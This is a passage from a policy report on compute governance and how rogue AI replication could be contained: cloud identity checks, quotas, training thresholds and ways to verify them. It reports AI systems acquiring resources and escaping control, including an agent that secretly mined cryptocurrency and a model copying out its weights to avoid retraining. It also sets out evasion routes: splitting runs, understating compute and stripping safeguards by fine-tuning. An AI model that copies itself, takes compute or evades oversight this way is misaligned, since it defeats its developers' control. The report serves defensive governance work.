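Running a model's weights takes chips, so controls on compute may still prevent their use after they leave the data centre. These controls also matter when the weights stay there, because an AI system inside the data centre can take chips, money or accounts without permission.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

METR's researchers defined the ability in question three years before they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call an AI system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

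- earn money, whether by freelance work or by crime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- set up its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- notice that a strategy has failed and switch to another

The definition doesn't require a system to be able to steal its own weights or escape its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this out on purpose so that the definition would cover a model whose weights someone else has leaked or stolen. The agents they tested in 2023 were far from meeting the definition, and completed only the easiest of 12 sample tasks.

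The main concern is how many copies of an AI system could run. Testing one copy reveals little about what thousands or millions could do over years of running time. The copies could spend their earnings on running more copies, buying faster chips or training better successors. Even crude crimes such as ransomware could do serious damage at that scale.

An AI system could acquire computing power by five broad routes. It could rent chips from a cloud provider, buy chips and have them installed, hijack somebody else's machines, or use its developer's machines, on which it is already running. It could also get people to rent or buy chips for it, whether or not they realise whom they are working for.

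### What one copy needs

A chip computes quickly only with weights that are in its memory, so memory sets the smallest number of chips that can run a model. If a model has N parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up b bytes, the weights need

M = N × b

bytes of memory. Two bytes per parameter is common. Rounding the numbers more coarsely brings this down to one byte or half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

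| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Fewest chips with 80 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 1 |
| 122 billion | 2 | 244 GB | 4 |
| 122 billion | 1 | 122 GB | 2 |
| 122 billion | 0.5 | 61 GB | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| 10 trillion | 1 | 10,000 GB | 125 |

Real installations need somewhat more, because the chips must also hold the text that the model is working on.

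*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly published model with 122 billion parameters, on two H100s. The weights took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per parameter. The paper puts the rent for the two chips at $5 to $8 an hour, so running one copy continuously would cost about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. A thousand copies would need 2,000 H100s and cost about $44 million to $70 million a year.

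That is a large sum in total, but each copy would only have to earn $8 an hour to cover even the higher rent, and one that earned $16 an hour could pay for a second copy. It is much less certain whether an AI system could earn that steadily without a legal identity and without being caught. A copy's electricity use would not reveal it, because two H100s draw about 2.5 kilowatts at the rate that Sastry and colleagues calculate for large clusters, roughly as much as an electric kettle.

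Smaller models are even cheaper to run. Air and colleagues also tested a 27-billion-parameter model that runs on a single A100, an older Nvidia accelerator, at $1 to $2 an hour. They note that the best consumer graphics cards are becoming able to run models of that size.

A leading commercial model would probably cost much more to run. Suppose it has 10 trillion parameters at one byte each and runs on 20 servers with eight H100s apiece. At the same rent per chip, the installation would cost $3.5 million to $5.6 million a year. It would not need the very fast networking that training requires, because each server only has to pass a small intermediate result to the next. If that result is 33,000 bytes for each token (a word or part of a word), a connection of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, this single copy of the model could run 300 agents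 at 50 tokens a second each. This assumes that the model uses only about a quarter of its parameters for each token, and a poor connection would slow everything down. Because one copy could run so many agents, the number of copies is a weak guide to how much work a rogue system can do.

### What AI systems can already do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures the necessary skills separately. Its RepliBench benchmark has 20 evaluations covering four stages: obtaining weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and keeping access to it. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying compute from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two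 models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The five best models did well at getting compute and money, but struggled to install themselves and keep their access. This is a problem for controls at the point of sale, because buying compute is one of the stages that models find easiest. However, the tests used simplified versions of the real tasks, and a real system would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could try again, but each failure might alert someone. The UK AI Security Institute thought that the models it had tested, which developers had released by October 2025, were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

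Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told an agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the model there. The table gives the results for the first server in the series. A run counts as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Successes among runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
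| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead. Their results measure skill at breaking in and installing a model, but not the hard step of getting their own weights past the developer's security. The Qwen models copied themselves, and in a further trial the 27-billion-parameter model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

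The researchers had made the task easy. They built the target servers themselves, gave each one a simple flaw and no defences, and told the agent where to find it. Every target also had suitable accelerators, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have such accelerators and are also reachable and open to attack.

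The Hugging Face attack two months later weakened the reservation that the test servers were poorly defended, because the agents broke into a real company's servers. No published evidence shows that they installed copies of themselves there, but that reservation now looks less reassuring than the shortage of accelerators that an intruder could take over.

### Whether they would try

There is less evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate than on whether they can. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, but other researchers have set up circumstances in which models did try. According to Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Zhang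 and colleagues put models under operational pressure and gave them access to a system that manages clusters of machines. More than half of the models tried to replicate.

The clearest case of an AI system acquiring resources unprompted occurred during a company's own training run. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an AI agent named ROME, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the developers' training servers early one morning. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts kept returning, and the developers found from their training records that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

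The agent had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and diverted GPUs meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the agent tries actions and receives rewards for good results.

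This account relies on the developers' own reading of their logs and gives no figures for the chips, hours or earnings involved. It also doesn't establish whether the agent had a lasting aim to gain resources or only stumbled on an odd use of its tools. That distinction matters less to someone responsible for the chips, because in either case an AI system took computing power that its developers had assigned to something else. The developers learned of this through a firewall.

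### Which controls close which routes

No single control covers all five routes. The entries below are inferences from how each control works.

| Route | Most useful control | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Renting | Identity checks by cloud providers | Small rentals, careless providers, front companies |
| Buying | Identity checks by sellers, and records of who owns each chip | Chips already sold, and consumer graphics cards |
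| Hijacking | Better security on servers, and alerts about unusual use | Owners who don't notice |
| The developer's own machines | Quotas and accounting for each job | Misuse within an approved job |
| Working through people | Checks on a company's owners and the source of its money | Real people who help willingly or without knowing |

Controls on buying depend on knowing where chips go after their first sale, and most of the world's existing accelerators have no such record.

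### Customer identity checks

Banks have to find out who their customers are, under rules known as know-your-customer or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose something similar for anyone who rents out large amounts of AI compute. They designed it mainly to make powerful AI development visible and to keep barred foreign customers away from American chips. It would work roughly as follows:

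1. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into a total number of operations. It sets warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold.
2. A customer approaching the threshold supplies its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors.
3. It also names the people who own or control it, with their dates of birth, home addresses and the numbers of their identity documents. An owner here is anyone with at least 25% of the company or substantial control over it.
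4. The provider checks these details against government registers at home and abroad.
5. The customer explains in outline what the compute is for, and the provider looks into anyone to whom the customer sublets it.
6. The provider compares the customer with official risk profiles and reports any match to the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list or money from an unclear source.
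7. The provider keeps records and watches for changes in use. It cuts off a customer who reaches the threshold without having passed the checks.

Egan and Heim consider the possibility that an AI system could itself be a customer. In a footnote, they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and looks for more compute, and they want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This check would stop a system that can offer only an invented name, but it would be less effective against one that has persuaded a real person to register a company.

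A larger problem is that the threshold is too high to catch a model running only a few copies. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount of compute used to train a model like GPT-4, on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP. Two H100s working at peak speed without a break perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations a year, so a customer using them to run one copy of the 122-billion-parameter model would need roughly 80 years to reach the threshold. A thousand copies would reach it in about a month if they shared an account, but not if each had its own. Splitting work across accounts is also a problem for training limits, but it is easier here because the copies don't have to work together. Egan and Heim's scheme also excludes inference, which is most of what an escaped model would do.

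Egan and Heim's scheme fits their aim of finding frontier developers without burdening everyone else. To catch an escaped model, providers would have to check customers who rent just one or two accelerators, including students and small start-ups. Egan and Heim mention a possible compromise, with light checks on all cloud customers and the full procedure only above the threshold. Light checks would at least attach a name to every account.

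Banking is a mixed precedent. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Customers then began splitting transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and shell companies still help criminals hide. Egan and Heim put the cost of compliance with financial-crime rules at $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. A scheme for a few large AI developers would cost far less, but it would become more like the banking rules as it covered more small customers.

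### Can legitimate rental be closed to rogue systems?

Researchers disagree about how much such checks could achieve. Some think it is hard to stop an AI system from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending that money on compute. Renting compute involves an account, a payment and a machine at a known address. The more work a rogue system does, the more traces it leaves, which makes it easier to find and shut down.

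Others think this underestimates how many chips are already in circulation. Untracked accelerators and gaming cards are spread all over the world, and many sellers and rental firms do little to check their customers. One participant in the debate reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, without an identity check. That is only an anecdote, but 24 H100s could run 12 copies of the 122-billion-parameter model. If large providers tightened their checks, a rogue system could pay people to buy hardware, set up a false start-up, or move to a country that had kept its rules loose to attract business. It could also split into many small groups, so that finding one would not lead to the rest.

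The two sides are closer than they first appear. Those who doubt that rental can be closed to rogue systems think governments probably couldn't eliminate every copy. But they still expect governments to be able to shut rogue systems out of most of the chip supply, and they expect the systems' position to worsen as sellers handle newer and better chips more carefully. They don't claim that a rogue system could match a large company's computing power, or that the ability to survive would by itself make one dangerous.

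They seem to be right on that narrower point. Banks know far more about their customers than cloud providers do, yet they have not eliminated money laundering. But a control that limits a rogue system to dozens of copies instead of thousands is still worth having unless the model is so capable that dozens are enough, and nobody can be sure in advance whether a model that escapes will be that capable.

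### What cloud providers can see and do

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for companies that supply compute: securing it, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They consider some roles much more feasible than others.

As securers, providers protect buildings, hardware and networks, which makes hijacking harder. Heim and colleagues consider the usual measures good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers do their part, but not against persistent experts with ample resources. Customers are responsible for securing their own software and passwords, and an AI system that obtains a customer's password can use the rented chips without attacking the provider.

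Record keeping is the easiest role because providers already do most of it. Records won't stop a rental, but investigators can use them afterward to trace a suspicious machine to a customer, and might also find other accounts with the same owner or means of payment.

Besides the identity checks above, verification includes working out what kind of computation a customer is running. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably recognise large training runs and large-scale inference from general data, without reading the customer's code. But a single copy of an AI system running on two chips would look much like a small company's use of a published model, and the proposal would spare small customers most of this scrutiny anyway.

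Compute providers can easily close an account, but Heim and colleagues say that providers can't currently block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They list a worm-like AI system among the cases in which a provider might step in, but the provider would first need to learn from another source which account to close. If a developer announced that one of its models had escaped, providers could not simply search all their machines for it.

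Encryption makes such a search harder, because the confidential computing that protects a developer's weights from theft can also prevent a provider from seeing a stolen model on its own chips. Attestation might solve this by letting customers prove certain facts about their work without revealing the rest, though Heim and colleagues think it needs more research. Providers would also have to require it as a condition of renting, since a rogue system would be unlikely to provide such proof voluntarily.

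### Payment checks

A false identity is more useful to a customer with money, so payment checks can catch a customer whose papers look genuine. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider could cut off a company with unclear funding unless it explains where its money comes from. The identity checks that Barnett and colleagues want from financial services and job platforms would also help.

These checks work best against a system that acts alone and uses ordinary banks. They are weaker if the provider accepts cryptocurrency, because anyone can create a wallet without showing an identity document. An AI system with access to chips can also try to mine cryptocurrency itself, as ROME did. A provider could refuse cryptocurrency and prepaid cards for accelerator rentals, but a person hired by the system could still pay with a normal credit card.

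When an intruder hijacks an account, the account's owner pays for the computing power the intruder uses. Two H100s at the rates above would add about $3,700 to $5,800 to a monthly bill. A small firm would probably notice that, but a company that spends millions might not, unless it had set an alert for unexpected use. Such alerts are cheap and work whether the intruder is a person or an AI system.

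### Quotas and accounting inside AI companies

An AI system that is already running on its developer's chips doesn't have to rent computing power or prove its identity to a provider. If it had the kind of administrator control that OpenAI's agents gained over a research cluster in July 2026, it would have better access than most paying customers and little need to get computing power elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues apply their proposals to companies that supply compute to themselves, so that a developer can't avoid the rules by calling its use internal. Their proposals were meant for human rule-breakers, but the same accounting for compute use could apply to AI agents. Every job would have a named employee responsible for it and a limit on chips and hours. The software that assigns chips would reject any job that had no owner or exceeded its limit. A separate system would measure what the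 chips did, and staff would investigate any job that used more chip-hours than its results should have required.

The measurement has to be fine-grained. In a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a copy running on two chips uses 0.01% of the chips. If the company's records were accurate only to within 1%, it could overlook the use of 200 chips, enough for 100 copies of the 122-billion-parameter model. The company could therefore learn very little from total electricity use or total chip-hours. It could detect an unauthorised copy from records of each job and each chip, but only if a person or an automatic check compares them with what the company approved.

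Compute accounting and network monitoring detect different activity. Alibaba Cloud's firewall exposed ROME because mining and the remote connection produced outside traffic. A copy that worked only inside the cluster would produce none, and only a mismatch in the usage records might reveal it. An agent with administrator control could alter those records or raise its own quota, so the company would have to run the accounting on a system that no agent can change.

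Quotas also limit how much computing agents use, but not what they use it for. The attack on Hugging Face needed no extra chips, and an agent with a large research budget could likewise do unauthorised work inside an approved job without exceeding any limit. This problem grows as companies give agents bigger budgets and longer tasks, and solving it requires someone to examine what the agents are doing with the chips.

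Developers' safety policies have become less strict about autonomous replication. Anthropic once treated this ability as a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the risks it tracks to a research category, so the ability no longer holds up a release. Air and colleagues measured the rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models that Anthropic released nine months apart, after the first of these changes.

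## Enforcing limits on training

Identity checks and quotas deal with AI systems that already exist. A training limit applies earlier, to the company or state that would create one. An authority sets a compute threshold. The developer counts the operations in its training run and reports the total, somebody checks the report, and the authority acts if the run exceeded the threshold. Lawmakers have written rules for most of these steps, but the checking still relies almost entirely on what the developer says.

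### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to train the model. It may also argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. As passed in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. From August 2026, the Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

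The compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many more models than intended. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Ansari, Erben, Negele et al., 2025) recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Raising it makes sense for watching the few leading developers, but a rule aimed at a fixed dangerous ability would need a threshold that falls over time.

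The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that the authority adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests of ability with less compute than any earlier model. They admit that such tests are still imprecise and would need a large safety margin.

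According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required reporting of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and of clusters with fast enough networking that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that a government can administer such reporting, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a developer had reason to lie.

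### A threshold that forbids training

A draft treaty from MIRI uses thresholds much more severely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that could destroy humanity. Their draft has these limits:

| Training compute | Rule |
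|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including further training of older models | Forbidden |

A developer in the middle band would hand over all its training code and an estimate of the compute, and would give supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and would check that it used only methods from an approved list. The coalition's technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities, and could authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

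The ban starts at a tenth of the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would not trigger the EU's presumption but would be illegal to train under the draft. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit as of mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many of the weights are already public.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the threshold is as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them in advance. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and the usual formulas for predicting performance from compute assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI also expects one or two years to pass before any treaty takes effect, by which time a run of that size would produce a more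 capable model than it does now. MIRI calls the figure a gamble.

MIRI estimates that a training run at this cautious limit costs about a million dollars, so the ban would apply to many firms and research groups that are nowhere near the frontier. Whether such a broad ban is reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

The two kinds of threshold also need different standards of proof. If the EU misses a run, it can still impose its duties when it finds out, but an authority enforcing a ban has to detect the run before it finishes, because by then the model that the treaty was supposed to prevent already exists.

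### Counting the operations

The compute in a run is the number of chips n, times each chip's top speed s, times the share of that speed the run actually uses u, times the duration t:

C = n × s × u × t

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Some of that speed goes to waste while the chip waits for data, so suppose the run uses 40% of it. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. To reach the EU threshold in that time, a developer needs

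n = 10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2,900 chips

A training run that takes 100 days would finish in ten days with ten times as many chips. An authority that wanted to stop the run could not rely on quarterly reports, because the run could start and finish between two of them.

An obvious way for a developer to cheat is to understate the share of speed used. A cloud provider's invoices would show 2,900 chips in use for 100 days, which at full speed comes to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer used 40% of that speed but claimed 30%, it would report 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the threshold, and the invoices would be consistent with either percentage.

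Number formats also make operations harder to count. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so "one operation" can mean different amounts of work. Scher and colleagues propose counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer couldn't lower its total by switching formats.

It is hard to say where one training run ends and another begins. A developer might train a model to just under the limit, enlarge it and continue training, or keep refining it until it is unclear whether it is still the same model. The draft treaty partly addresses this problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training runs and capping post-training separately. Distillation and using more compute at inference can also raise a model's abilities without adding to its own training count.

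### Five ways to check the count

Ansari rates both provider records and, where customers cooperate, workload classification as usable now. He places the other three methods at the research stage.

| Method | Input | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Chips, hours, power and network use | An upper limit on a customer's compute | Developers with their own chips, or with several providers |
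| Workload classification | Patterns in how the chips work | A judgement that a job is training, inference or something else | Deliberate disguise |
| On-chip metering | Operations counted inside the chip | A total for each chip | Tampering, and no link to a particular model |
| Guarantee processor | All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip | A verifiable record of a run | A single component to defeat |
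| Replay of training steps | Saved weights, code and data | Confirmation that the declared work took place | Work on chips that nobody declared |

Provider records give an upper limit on the computing used for training, because a customer can't use more than the provider supplied, but they don't show whether it went into one large run or twenty small ones. Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the estimate with measurements that many providers already take, such as how busy each chip is and how much data passes between machines. Power readings are of limited help because consumption doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

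Google and several other developers own their data centres, and others have close financial ties to their cloud provider. Heim and colleagues warn that in these cases both the developer and the provider gain from a false report. They want such firms to face outside scrutiny and perhaps direct inspections, with protection for whistleblowers. Many of the leading developers are in this position, so cloud records can't be the main check on them.

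Workload classification is an attempt to recognise training from how a job uses chips and the network. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, exchange data within the cluster in regular patterns and send little data outside it. Heim and colleagues outline a process in which a provider would record examples of known jobs on its own hardware, train a classifier on them and ask large customers to declare what they were running. A mismatch between the declaration and the classifier's result, or a low-confidence result, would lead to an investigation.

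The most quoted result is 95% accuracy on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. Ansari presents it as accuracy in detecting AI training, but Heim and colleagues describe an easier task, distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even if the 5% error rate held in practice, it could be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 large, lawful jobs and the classifier misread 5% of them, the provider would file 50 unfounded reports on its customers.

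A developer could disguise training by using unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient code. This wastes computing power, which may deter a company when a run costs tens of millions of dollars but is less likely to deter a state. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder for the classifier to detect, because much of it consists of the model generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference.

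On-chip metering would measure the share of a chip's speed that is used, which otherwise has to be guessed. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but the manufacturer built them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat because the chip's control software can access them. A design by Petrie instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and the chip needs fresh authorisation when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects that proper defences against tampering would need more room.

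Such a meter is years away. Ansari repeats a 2024 estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become common. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. Even a working meter would count everything a chip did, for any purpose, so someone would still have to identify the chips used in a given training run and add up their counts for that run.

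A guarantee processor could do that adding up. Under the FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal, this second processor would sit next to the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data would pass through it. It could record how much computing went into a run without counting any of it twice, identify the training data by a digital fingerprint, and show that the chip had not performed a forbidden operation. If someone broke the seal, the processor would erase its secret keys and might permanently disable the chip.

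This would give an inspector most of what a training limit needs. But Ansari notes that nobody has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through another processor would reduce speed. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. They also doubt that states would accept fully automatic enforcement, which states might see as violating their sovereignty.

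In the remaining method, called proof of training, an inspector checks the developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs which data it used in between. In a version by Shavit, the chip's firmware records fingerprints of the weights so that the developer can't rewrite the log later. The inspector picks an interval, loads the weights from its start, repeats the logged steps and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. To protect trade secrets, the two sides could do this on a neutral cluster that both trust.

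The inspector can check a training run by repeating a random sample of it. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 100 of them. Thirty random checks would find at least one false interval about 96% of the time, using 3% of the original compute. If the developer had falsified only ten, the same number of checks would find one about 26% of the time. Because chips differ slightly, even an honest result may not be reproduced exactly, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can try to exploit.

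Replay is much more useful when combined with a full count of chip-hours. Scher and colleagues would have the operator of each monitored cluster declare all its work, and the technical body would then rerun samples of it. If the declared jobs are genuine and account for all the hours, those chips had no time left for a secret run. On-site inspectors, cameras and power measurements would support this until better hardware arrives. Where the technical body still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. That seems the most credible way to enforce a ban with existing chips, though few companies or states would welcome it.

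### Splitting a run across providers

A developer can stay under a reporting threshold by dividing its run among compute providers, much as bank customers split deposits to avoid reports. This doesn't require any new technique. The developer could train on 2,900 H100s at one provider for 25 days, then move the half-trained model to another provider and continue. If it used four providers, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

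Heim and colleagues would therefore have providers record the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total compute used. A customer with 2,900 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so a provider may have reason to ask questions on the first day. But the developer can also split the training run into much smaller pieces. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that divides the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, into 58 pieces of 10²² FLOP each. Three H100s could complete one piece in about 100 days.

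One provider can easily connect jobs in its own data centres, and several providers could connect jobs across companies if they shared customer identities and compute totals. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible because few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier run. They acknowledge that sharing this information between rivals could raise competition-law problems, and they want a system that reveals as little as possible. The system would depend on reliable identity checks, since 58 shell companies with different apparent owners would look like 58 customers.

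They also argue that a well-placed threshold discourages developers from splitting training across providers. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to build the next generation while staying below it at each one. This works for a threshold that moves with the frontier. The threshold gives little protection against a developer who only wants to go slightly over it, because two providers are enough for that.

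### Training across many sites at once

A developer that wants to avoid large clusters has to make distant chips train one model together. In ordinary training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. Low-communication methods let each site train its own copy for many steps before the sites merge their changes. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 this way merged their changes only once every 38 minutes.

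Writing in April 2026, Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. That is the largest size he reports, but the figure comes from an earlier paper, and larger runs may have followed. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, but enough to require approval under the draft treaty.

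Limits on networking do little to prevent this. One American idea was to cap communication outside an approved group of chips at one gigabyte a second. A site that sent out all the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, every 38 minutes would need about 9 megabytes a second, less than 1% of that cap. Ansari quotes Al Ramiah and colleagues as warning that such caps are becoming less effective.

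Mueller argues more generally that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and adds that if distributed training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

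In response, Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft also forbids owners from networking small clusters together, but an authority could enforce this only if it noticed the networking.

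The table shows how many clusters of the permitted size it would take to finish a run in 100 days. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculation and ignores any loss from slow connections.

| Run | H100s | Sites with 16 each | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | about 18 | $9 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | about 180 | $90 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | about 1,800 | $900 million |

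Mueller's objection looks weak for the largest runs. An authority doesn't have to control all computing to notice someone buying 29,000 accelerators and installing them in 1,800 places, and it is unclear whether low-communication methods can keep up with the frontier. Distributing a run over a few large data centres wouldn't hide it either, because inspectors could monitor each one. His objection is much stronger near the draft's limit. A medium-sized company could set up eighteen small sites, and MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

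The draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, specifically to hinder distributed training. This presumably works because each site normally has to hold the whole model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a site at the limit could train a model of around 80 billion parameters. The limit would obstruct very large models more than small ones, and researchers are looking for ways to train with less memory.

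The remaining option is to lower the thresholds. Scher and colleagues say that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s. A cheater would then need twice as many sites, but the authority would have to add many small owners to its list, and they expect clusters below 100 chips to be difficult to find even now. If only runs of 10²⁶ FLOP were dangerous, owners could safely keep 64 unmonitored H100s, which would take more than a century to complete such a run. A strict cluster limit is necessary only if much smaller runs are dangerous, and developers can spread those across sites most easily.

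## Governing models that have already been trained

A training limit applies to a model only while somebody is training it. Afterwards, anyone who holds the weights can run or alter the model with a tiny fraction of the original compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that inference with an efficiently trained 10²⁴ FLOP model takes around 10¹¹ FLOP. If that figure is per token, a 1,000-token answer takes one ten-billionth of the training compute. Once a dangerous model exists, an authority therefore has to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

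### Four ways around a training threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four techniques that can make a model more capable than one would expect from its training count. Their measurements date from 2024 or earlier, so they are a better guide to how the techniques work than to how much compute the techniques save today.

Fine-tuning is the most common way to change a trained model. The EU's AI Act probably counts fine-tuning compute towards its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but nearly every developer fine-tunes, mostly on a small scale. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They use a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. The smallest reduction in error they can confidently distinguish from chance is 2%, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times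 the compute, or 14.4% more.

A compute threshold for fine-tuning might catch a developer who passes off a second round of training as fine-tuning, but it would miss the removal of safeguards, because this takes so little compute. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Qi and colleagues broke models' safety training in 2024 with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards in minutes. A threshold low enough to catch this would also catch almost every hobbyist.

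The draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training has the narrower purpose of preventing large modifications of open models already in circulation. Even this would be hard to enforce, because a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach the cap in about 73 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

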